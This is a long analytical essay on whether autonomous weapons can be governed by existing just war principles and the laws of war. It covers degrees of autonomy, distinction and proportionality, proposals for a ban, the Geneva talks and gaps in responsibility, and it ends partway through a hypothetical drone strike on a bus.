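# How military ethicists and defence institutions reconcile autonomous weapons with just war principles

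## The just war rules, autonomous weapons and the argument in outline

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by a human operator. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to hunt enemy radars. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US government does not support such a ban. Some soldiers, military ethicists and defence ministries also think a general ban is unnecessary. In their view, the laws of war (the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict) already cover these weapons, so long as commanders remain responsible for how they use them.

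Most of this case comes from four groups of sources. The first is Paul Scharre, who served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then became a policy analyst at the Pentagon. He led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), the Washington think tank he later joined. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre urges armed forces to adopt the technology where it can make their attacks more precise and spare lives, but not to give up human judgment. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon but does not speak for it, produced its *AI Principles* (2019) after a 15-month study. The UK Ministry of Defence set out its own position in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI. The fourth group is ethicists who teach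 at military academies. They disagree among themselves, and some reject premises that the ministries take for granted.

### Just war theory

Just war theory is the traditional account of when people may go to war and how they may fight. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war, Seth Lazar places it between realism, roughly the view that moral judgment has no place in war, and pacifism, the view that war is never or almost never justified.

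Just war theory has two main parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war. Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012) list its usual criteria as just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, proportionality, reasonable hope of success and last resort. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during war, for which they list proportionality of means and discrimination (an older word for distinction). Good results alone are not enough to satisfy either part. Thomas Hurka points out in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide.

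The debate over autonomous weapons is mostly about conduct in war, because governments decide whether to go to war before these weapons come into play. The law also separates the decision to fight from the conduct of the fighting. Lazar, in *The Morality and Law of War*, describes the legal equality of combatants, under which soldiers on both sides have the same permissions and prohibitions, whether or not their cause is just. A lawyer can therefore ask whether a drone strike was lawful without first settling which side was right to fight. Some philosophers, known as revisionists, deny that morality works this way, and hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even when they attack only other soldiers. The debate over autonomous weapons generally follows the law on this point.

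Autonomy does raise one worry about how wars start. In a 2018 talk on his book, Scharre compared autonomous weapons on opposing sides to the trading programs that have caused sudden stock market crashes, and noted that no regulator can halt a war the way one can halt trading. He thought such a "flash war" rather implausible among physical weapons, which move slowly enough for people to react, and was more concerned about cyberspace.

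### The rules of conduct and their legal force

Distinction permits soldiers to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road. A civilian building can become a military objective during a war, for example if the enemy puts its headquarters in an empty school.

Proportionality applies to attacks that have already met the test of distinction. Civilians often live and work close to military objectives, and a lawful attack may kill some of them. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, such as destroying an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof. There is no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage, and both are forecasts. Commanders must decide in good faith on the information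 they have at the time, as the Defense Innovation Board notes. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, and a commander who attacks expecting excessive harm has broken the rule even if few civilians are hurt.

In just war theory, necessity forbids harm that the military aim does not require. If a patrol can close a bridge with a roadblock, it may not shell the houses at the far end. Lawyers also use "military necessity" more permissively, for the principle that justifies the measures needed to defeat the enemy unless another rule of war prohibits them.

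Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians. Before bombing an arms factory, a commander might check recent surveillance pictures, choose a smaller bomb, and strike at night when the workers have gone home. The duty covers only feasible steps, and a unit under fire can check less than staff planning next week's raid.

These moral rules have legal counterparts in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, Article 51 prohibits disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions. No single article covers necessity, but Article 57 comes close to the moral version by requiring attackers who can choose between objectives of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The United Kingdom has ratified the protocol. The United States has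 not, but customary law, which develops from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation, still binds its forces to much of the same content. The Defense Innovation Board lists five principles underlying the American version: military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honor. Humanity prohibits suffering that serves no military purpose, and honor requires a degree of fairness between enemies.

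Most of these rules govern how people use a weapon. A few concern the weapon itself, and make it unlawful everywhere if its designers meant it to cause unnecessary suffering or if nobody could direct it at a military objective. States check for this before they field a weapon, in a legal examination called a weapons review, which Article 36 of the protocol requires of its parties. A commander can still use an autonomous weapon unlawfully after it passes this review, just as with a rifle. Soldiers who seriously violate the rules can be prosecuted for war crimes, and under command responsibility their superiors sometimes can too.

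### Degrees of autonomy

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. Many writers start from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by the operator's role rather than by technical sophistication.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is in substance the one given at the start, though the 2023 version replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The directive also uses "select" in a technical sense, to mean identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may well have chosen the area and the type of target, but the weapon picks out the particular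 thing to hit.

The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys radars by crashing into them, is the standard example. According to Scharre, it can search over hundreds of kilometres and stay in the air for up to two and a half hours, and the people who launch it need not know where any radar is, or even whether there is one. He contrasts it with the high-speed anti-radiation missile that US Navy aircraft carry. Both weapons home in on radar signals, but the pilot fires the missile at a radar he or she already knows about, so only the Harpy selects its target in the directive's sense.

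A human-supervised weapon, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", is an autonomous weapon that operators can step in and stop before it does unacceptable damage. It counts as autonomous, rather than as something between autonomous and semi-autonomous, because it needs no further human input to attack. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is an example. Sailors normally make the firing decisions, but missiles can arrive faster than people can respond, so the gun also has a fully automatic mode in which it fires on anything whose altitude, speed and radar signature match set criteria. At least 30 countries have defensive systems of this general kind, such as the Patriot air defence system.

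A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Examples include the navy's anti-radiation missile and other "fire and forget" missiles that steer themselves after launch. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, control the exact timing of fire and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides what it attacks.

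The phrase "specific target group" is difficult to apply. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

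Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its technical capacity. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. On that account, the military uses the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, although they could plausibly operate autonomously.

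Many writers describe the same distinctions with a "loop". A person is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "out of the loop" when the weapon attacks unsupervised. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines, though a mine needs no further human decision before it explodes.

### Autonomy without AI

The Defense Innovation Board distinguishes autonomy from AI, though people often use "autonomous weapon" and "AI weapon" interchangeably. Autonomy concerns which tasks a weapon performs without an operator, while AI is a family of techniques for processing information, and some autonomous systems do not use it. For example, a gun that fires at any object above a certain speed on a certain course can follow a fixed rule that its engineers wrote out in full. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a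 Pentagon official made the same distinction when the department revised the directive, saying that not every autonomous weapon will contain AI, though AI will probably play a growing part.

AI can do military work that involves no autonomous weapon, such as sorting surveillance images for an analyst or planning the delivery of spare parts. Some newer autonomous weapons do use AI. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets after losing contact with its operators.

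The distinction affects which objections apply to which weapons. The objection that software trained on data behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings may apply to the V2U and have little bearing on a Harpy, which responds to radar signals. The objection that no person chose the particular target applies to both.

Some analysts think that even the directive's categories focus on the wrong thing. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal responds to a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordering an update of the directive.

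### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for governing autonomous weapons under existing law goes as follows.

1. The laws of war bind people, whatever weapon they use. An officer who sends out a drone has the same duties as one who orders an artillery barrage, and the Defense Innovation Board holds that existing rules can apply when new technologies enter a war.

2. Commanders can use autonomous weapons within those laws in some settings. Scharre's example is an undersea vehicle that hunts submarines. A large metal object under the water is not going to be a hospital or a school, although it might be a submarine from one's own side.

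3. A commander who chooses the weapon, the place and the time exercises the judgment that the rules require, and answers for the result. Judgment here does not mean manual control. The Congressional Research Service explains the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon.

4. Defence institutions can test weapons, review their legality and discipline their own people well enough to make steps 2 and 3 true in practice. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, a legal review and training for operators.

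5. So existing law can govern autonomy, and a general ban would forbid lawful uses.

Steps 2 and 3 are claims about what is possible, namely that these weapons can be used lawfully in some settings and that a commander's choices beforehand can amount to the required judgment. Step 4 is a claim about how actual armed forces behave. Without it, the argument would apply only to an ideally careful military. Step 5 contains two conclusions, and a reader could accept that the law can govern autonomous weapons but still favour a ban for another reason, such as doubt that states will obey the law.

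This argument is a reconstruction. No single author sets it out in exactly this form, and not every author accepts every step. Scharre, who supplies the best example for step 2, also says that using such a weapon lawfully in a crowded city would be very challenging, and he leaves open whether machines will ever be good enough to do it.

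## Whether autonomous weapons can be used lawfully, and whether that makes a ban unnecessary

The laws of war do not require a human to make each targeting decision, as Scharre pointed out in his 2018 talk. They regulate effects on the battlefield, such as deliberate attacks on civilians and excessive incidental harm. This provides much of the support for step 1, because rules about effects apply to whoever causes them, with whatever weapon. Step 2, the claim that commanders can use autonomous weapons lawfully in some settings, is harder to assess because it depends on both the weapon and the place.

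### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Few weapons are so hard to aim that the law prohibits them outright. In 1944 and 1945 Japan released thousands of bomb-carrying balloons to drift across the Pacific towards North America. The wind determined where they landed, so even a careful crew could not have used them lawfully.

Unlike the balloons, most existing autonomous weapons pass this test, because it requires roughly one realistic lawful use, such as sending a Harpy against an air defence battery. Passing therefore shows very little about whether the next use will be lawful.

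In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues that these weapons are not indiscriminate because, by definition, they can select targets. This doesn't follow, because a drone that picked vehicles at random would also select its targets in the directive's sense. It would be about as indiscriminate as the balloons. Whether a weapon is indiscriminate depends on how reliably it distinguishes what is military from what is civilian in the place where someone uses it.

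### The same weapon in two places

A hypothetical example shows how much location matters. Suppose a drone that hunts military vehicles correctly flags 95% of those it sees, wrongly flags 5% of the civilian vehicles it sees, and attacks everything it flags. A commander sends it first to a desert front where 90% of vehicles are military, then to a highway near a city where 1% are. It sees 10,000 vehicles in each place.

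| | Desert front | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military vehicles | 9,000 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Attacks on military vehicles (95%) | 8,550 | 95 |
| Attacks on civilian vehicles (5%) | 50 | 495 |
| Civilian share of all attacks | 50 / 8,600 = 0.6% | 495 / 590 = 84% |

The weapon is the same in both columns, and each civilian driver runs the same 5% risk. But the highway has many more civilian drivers and almost no military vehicles, so most of the vehicles the drone destroys there are civilian. With these error rates, half of all attacks hit civilians once military vehicles fall to 5% of the traffic.

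No treaty sets a permitted error rate, so these figures don't settle what is lawful. Still, the same weapon may be lawful in the desert and unlawful on the highway. A commander who knew the figures could hardly claim to be directing the highway attacks at military objectives. Even the desert attacks could break the rule on precautions if the crew could easily have checked the targets and didn't.

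Even if better software cut the false flags tenfold, to 0.5%, about a third of the attacks on the highway would still hit civilians. To lower that share to the desert's 0.6%, the drone could flag only about one civilian vehicle in 18,000.

The commander also has to know the mix of traffic, which can change within hours if refugees start driving through the desert. The error rates can change too. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that these systems tend to fail badly outside the conditions their designers planned for. He said armed forces should expect them to do worse in war than in peacetime tests, partly because the enemy will do creative things. His submarine hunter is a strong case for step 2 because there are so few civilian objects of that kind under the sea, and no influx of refugees will suddenly change the mix.

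### Why proportionality is harder to automate

Whether a vehicle is a tank has a right answer, so engineers can test software by counting how often it agrees with the labels on thousands of pictures. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI could probably learn to tell a rifle from a rake in a dark alley better than people can. It is much harder to determine whether the person holding the rifle is an enemy fighter. In some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may be a fighter who has just buried a bomb.

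Proportionality is harder still to automate. In another of Scharre's examples, an enemy tank is parked next to a hospital. The tank is a valid target, and software may have identified it perfectly and can estimate how many patients the explosion would kill. But somebody then has to decide whether destroying the tank is worth those deaths, and that is a value judgment. The tank may have run out of fuel, or it may be holding the one bridge that a division has to cross in the morning. Two conscientious commanders could disagree, and there is no set of agreed answers on which to train or test a machine.

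Armed forces can partly avoid the problem by having a person weigh civilian harm against military advantage in advance. If a commander confines the weapon to an area with no civilians, the machine doesn't need to make that judgement. This works only while the commander's information about the area remains accurate, so it suits a missile that flies for three minutes better than a Harpy that searches for hours.

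Deptula is more hopeful. He thinks programmers could write algorithms that deal with ethical issues lawfully at the speed of combat. He doesn't explain how a program would decide how many patients' deaths destroying a tank would justify.

### Whether machines need only do better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons need only comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He thinks they eventually can, because soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge. He has also supported a moratorium on fielding them until they reach that standard.

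Deptula similarly argues that software doesn't get tired, hungry or vengeful, and that a drone that can circle for hours has time to look again. He also cites his command of the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where Iraqi forces placed air defences close to legally protected sites. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and destroy a target by hitting it. He expects autonomous weapons to improve on this. But people chose those targets and flew those aircraft, so the episode is evidence for precision, which a semi-autonomous weapon can also have.

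Scharre considers the argument from precision very strong. In the Second World War, American bombers had to drop so many bombs to hit a single factory that they devastated the city around it. Guided bombs changed this so much that Americans came to expect drone strikes to kill no civilians. He adds that the argument holds only if armed forces are trying to spare civilians, and some aren't. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disputes the trend, and describes today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts as bringing "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". Both could be right, since an air force whose bombs each do less damage can still drop more of them or choose worse targets.

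Even if Arkin is right about the machines, the legal duty of precautions depends on what the particular attacker could feasibly have done, rather than on how a soldier would have performed. Suppose a drone makes fewer mistakes than the average infantryman, but an operator with a video link could have caught half of them. A commander who skipped that check for no good reason has breached the duty, even if the infantryman would have done worse. The comparison also has to be between machines and soldiers in the same place, as the vehicle example shows.

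Another argument is that a machine has no life to protect. Soldiers sometimes fire at someone they are unsure about because they could be killed if they wait. A machine can wait, move closer or let the person go, and the worst result is a broken machine. Arkin counts this in favour of autonomous weapons, and an American statement to the Geneva talks, quoted by Deptula, lists less need for immediate fire in self-defence among the benefits of autonomy. But it also weakens the case for letting the machine kill, because if holding fire puts nobody's life at risk, the people who send the machine lose the usual excuse for shooting when in doubt.

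This argument has limited force in law, because soldiers may attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat, including ones who are asleep. It is stronger as a moral argument from necessity. It is weak where the machine is defending people, because even though a Phalanx gun has no life to lose, the sailors on its ship do.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, rejects autonomous weapons for close combat on the ground, where he thinks a person must make the lethal decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same direction. He authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. He grants that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might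 have changed the outcome. But he argues that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that more data and computing power will not solve this problem, because AI computes and does not judge.

The story is weak support for that conclusion, because a person with every advantage made the mistake. It better supports an option that Arkin's comparison leaves out, a soldier helped by a machine. An autonomous weapon would have to outperform that combination, not just the soldier alone. Ramos predicts that the gap is permanent, but predictions about what AI will never do have often been wrong. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a new system often disproves this kind of criticism within six or eight months. He is still cautious about using AI to judge who is an enemy, because the right answer depends on context and good data is scarce. Ramos accepts that autonomous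 weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. So the two former Rangers nearly agree about step 2, and both see the most trouble where fighters and civilians mix.

### The case that the law already prohibits them

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, rejects step 2 altogether. She argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that existing law already makes fully autonomous weapons unlawful everywhere. She thinks a treaty would help educate people about the law but isn't strictly necessary. She agrees with the defence ministries that existing law is sufficient, but draws the opposite conclusion about whether these weapons are lawful.

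Her first argument is that programs that learn are unpredictable "black boxes", whose decisions even their programmers cannot foresee. She imagines a weapon sent to attack members of ISIS that "learns" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian state also calls the protesters terrorists, watches them and detains them. Since nobody can rule out such results, she holds that states must treat these weapons as potentially indiscriminate.

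This is a good argument against the weapon she describes, which roams without regard to time or place and can override its original restrictions by learning. The Phalanx and the Harpy don't do that. Many AI systems stop learning before deployment, although they can still behave strangely in unfamiliar situations. Her argument therefore supports a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can bound in advance, but not on the submarine hunter.

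Second, she argues that the law obliges commanders to oversee all battlefield operations or face criminal liability. She thinks oversight requires something like the conditions that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey has proposed, under which a person understands the situation around each attack, can notice unexpected changes, has time to deliberate and can call the attack off. As she says, requiring this would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

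For criminal liability, O'Connell cites command responsibility, which covers a superior's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. That is far from a requirement to supervise each attack live. A gunner who fires a shell at a target 20 kilometres away cannot call it back, and nobody thinks that alone makes artillery unlawful. Scharre's reading, that the law leaves open who or what makes the targeting decision, fits existing practice better. O'Connell also argues that killing by machine violates human dignity even if the machine makes no mistakes. That objection belongs with the question of who must decide to kill.

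### Escalation

An autonomous weapon could comply with every rule of conduct in war and still start a war. Suppose an armed robotic boat in disputed waters sinks another country's warship for coming too close. The attack satisfies distinction and proportionality because it hit a military target and harmed no civilians. Yet the two countries may now be at war without either government having chosen it.

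The United Nations Charter restricts when states may use force. O'Connell argues that if a weapon is used in violation of the Charter, its compliance with the rules for conduct in war is irrelevant. She thinks defenders of autonomous weapons mostly skip the question of whether force may be used at all.

Scharre's worry is more practical. He told 80,000 Hours that a government can tell an officer to defend himself but not to start a war, and the officer will work out roughly what that means. He isn't sure that a machine would. After an incident, the other side may not know whether the government intended what the machine did, and leaders may feel they have to respond. Rivals also push each other to move faster. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions.

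Scharre says there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, and doubts that a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. But escalation is still a gap in step 5, because a state could follow the rules of conduct perfectly and still risk it.

### Past bans and narrower limits

If the submarine hunter is lawful, step 5 is right that a general ban would forbid lawful uses, but this doesn't show that a ban is a mistake. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines also forbids uses that could comply with the rules, such as a fenced and marked minefield far from any village. The states that joined it judged that a complete prohibition was worth losing those uses. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise be worthwhile if states obeyed it and it prevented enough misuse.

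Deptula argues that Russia and China will develop autonomous weapons whatever they sign, so a ban would restrain only the countries that keep their word. He thinks a credible deterrent will do more to encourage restraint, though he also supports international guidelines and shared standards. O'Connell replies that states which use the weapons despite a ban will be breaking the law, and that people also argued from inevitability to excuse the bombing of undefended cities when aeroplanes were new. O'Connell's reply answers the claim that a ban would be legally pointless, but not Deptula's fear of losing a war to a country that cheats.

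In *Army of None*, Scharre describes the mixed record of earlier weapons bans, going back to the medieval Church's attempt to prohibit the crossbow. He suggests that a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is and how many countries have to cooperate, and finds that simple, clear prohibitions work best. Most of these factors count against a ban on autonomous weapons, because these weapons are useful, many countries can build them, and the difference between a semi-autonomous drone and an autonomous one may lie in software that no inspector can see from outside.

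The ICRC points to successful treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and to the ban on blinding lasers. The laser ban is the closest precedent, because states agreed to it before use of the weapons became widespread. But armies could give up blinding lasers much more easily than a weapon that still works when the enemy jams its radio link.

Scharre does not oppose limits. *Army of None* sets out several options, including a full ban, a ban on weapons that target people, "rules of the road" and a general principle about human judgment. In the 2018 talk he said there was a case for banning weapons that target people, but stressed that he was not adopting it himself. The case rested on the difficulty of recognising surrender. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who has given up or is too badly hurt to fight. A machine could look for raised hands and a white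 cloth, but the enemy would have to know that this was the signal, and could then fake it and keep advancing.

He went somewhat further when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He called a global ban "just not realistic", because no major military power supports one and because Russia's invasion of Ukraine has changed how countries look at weapons such as landmines. But he also called the present lack of rules dangerous, and said a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons was worth exploring. He said a crew can escape a weapon that targets tanks by climbing out and running away, but people have no such escape from a weapon that targets people. He thinks armed forces would lose less by giving up anti-personnel autonomous weapons than by giving up ones that attack radars or ships, though he admits that jamming in Ukraine creates a military case for the anti-personnel kind.

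His other proposals are mostly about accidents and escalation. He wants nuclear powers to agree to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. He also suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Cold War deal that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters. It would cover tense periods of peace, and he doesn't expect it to hold in wartime. Finally, he wants common norms for testing, and "circuit breakers" that stop a system after a certain point until a person lets it continue.

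### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Decisions require consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. By 2018, the meetings had totalled about five weeks, according to Scharre. Creutz reports in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) that most states have called for regulation.

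Negotiators have been working on a middle option between a general ban and no new law, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law and regulate the others. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations and urged states to adopt it or something stronger. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

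A conference in November had to decide what to do next. The Red Cross, supported by the UN secretary-general and the Pope, wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. On 21 November the diplomats agreed to spend two years working out possible rules, but did not decide whether the rules will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

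The United Kingdom argued in earlier rounds of talks that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles with prohibitions based on that law. British policy separately rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement.

The Red Cross agrees with these governments about responsibility. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. But she also said that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral red line, and that better technology cannot change this. Until states agree on further rules, autonomous weapons remain subject to the general laws of war and any limits each country sets for itself.

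## Who must decide to kill, and who answers for mistakes

Step 3 of the argument claims both that a commander's choices beforehand amount to the required judgment and that the commander answers for the result. One could be true without the other. A factory owner may have to answer for an accident on the night shift even though he was asleep and decided nothing.

Governments agreed in 2019 on guiding principles under which people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. A United Nations (2022) paper repeats these principles. But agreeing that someone must be responsible doesn't guarantee that there will always be someone it is fair to blame.

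### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) contains the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has detected that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should charge instead, and rejects each candidate.

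Sparrow starts with the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares them to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home.

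Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks holding the officer responsible is fair when a weapon is merely inaccurate. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

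The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and he doubts that a machine will ever suffer in a way that could satisfy a victim's family. If one could, we would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. If no one can, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to take the blame. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them to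 fight, so the adults who do this are responsible.

Sparrow also means much more by "autonomous" than the Pentagon does. His machine acts on reasons of its own, with something like beliefs and desires. A Harpy picks out a radar without either, and Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his time raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Newer weapons that use trained AI are harder to classify. Even without desires, they can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and such unpredictability is Sparrow's main reason for not holding programmers responsible.

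### Command responsibility needs a criminal subordinate

Command responsibility seems the obvious way to close the gap. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under them. Under Article 86, superiors are liable for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, applies a similar rule to military commanders. They are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes, and the crimes resulted from their failure to exercise control properly.

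Both rules presuppose that a subordinate has committed a crime or breach. A machine can't commit either because, as George Lucas (2013) explains in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, it has no beliefs, intentions or desires. So the officer who launched Sparrow's aircraft has not failed to prevent a subordinate's crime, because no subordinate committed one. The doctrine still applies to human subordinates. If a lieutenant deliberately sends a drone to attack a village, a captain who knew of the plan and did nothing is liable.

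The defenders' reply therefore has to rest on the commander's direct responsibility for using the weapon, just as a soldier is responsible for firing a rifle. Scharre argued this way in a lecture reported by Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. He said that an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle, and that the rules of war bind people.

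In a master's thesis at Duke University, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Mackenzie Eason puts crossbows, machine guns, guided missiles and autonomous weapons on one continuum, and challenges critics to say where on it something fundamentally new begins. A good commander knows that a machine gun's bullets may spread across eight inches at 100 yards and ten feet at 800, and won't use the gun to kill one man in a crowded market. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, objected that commanders can't be expected to understand the complex programming of an autonomous weapon. Eason replies that they need to know what the weapon can and can't do, just as a warship's captain knows what its air defence system can do without knowing the code.

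That is a good reply to Heyns, but the continuum proves less than Eason hopes. Cases can differ clearly even when no exact line divides them, just as some men are clearly bald although baldness has no exact threshold. The two weapons also differ, because bullets scatter around a point the gunner chose, while a drone that mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher can hit a bus anywhere in the area it searches.

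Deane-Peter Baker is an associate professor of ethics at UNSW Canberra, which teaches Australian officer cadets. According to UNSW Canberra's *Associate Professor Deane Baker*, Australia's special forces command chose him to design its ethics training after the Brereton report, an inquiry into unlawful killings in Afghanistan. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), he concludes that the objections to autonomous weapons, even taken together, do not justify a ban. His earlier book, *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), recommends comparing these weapons to mercenaries and military working dogs instead of the robots of science fiction. A dog acts on its own and sometimes bites the wrong person, and nobody can put it on trial. Armies didn't need a new theory of responsibility for this, because the dog has a handler. The comparison works best for a weapon that stays near its operators, and less well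 for a Harpy hundreds of kilometres away.

### Three attacks on a bus

Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt rocket launchers along a valley road, and it destroys a bus and kills 20 civilians. Whether anyone is responsible depends on why the drone hit the bus.

**The commander knew the setting was unsuitable.** That morning she read a report that refugees had started using the road, and she knew that the drone often mistook buses for launchers. Her decision was reckless, so there is no gap in responsibility, even though she never chose this particular bus.

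Her case also weakens Sparrow's argument about commanders. If nobody can predict what a weapon will attack, an officer who knows this and launches it near civilians obviously risks their lives. We blame a zookeeper who lets a tiger loose in a market, even though he doesn't control whom it mauls. Sparrow can still argue that the officer may be to blame for a different wrong from the one committed. In his example, somebody may be guilty of recklessly launching the aircraft, but no human is guilty of deciding to kill men who had surrendered.

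Even recklessness can be difficult to prosecute. Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, points out that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes when nobody has acted intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody is then criminally liable under existing international law. She relies on a Red Cross commentary, which describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally sets a higher standard, requiring intent and knowledge, including awareness that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read this as excluding mere recklessness, so a national court might convict an officer for reckless conduct that the international court could not punish.

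Testing should have found the fault. The drone misclassified the luggage on the roof of the bus as a row of launch tubes, and nobody had tested it on a bus with luggage. The commander had no reason to doubt the weapon's certificate, so the blame moves to the people who built, tested and approved the weapon.

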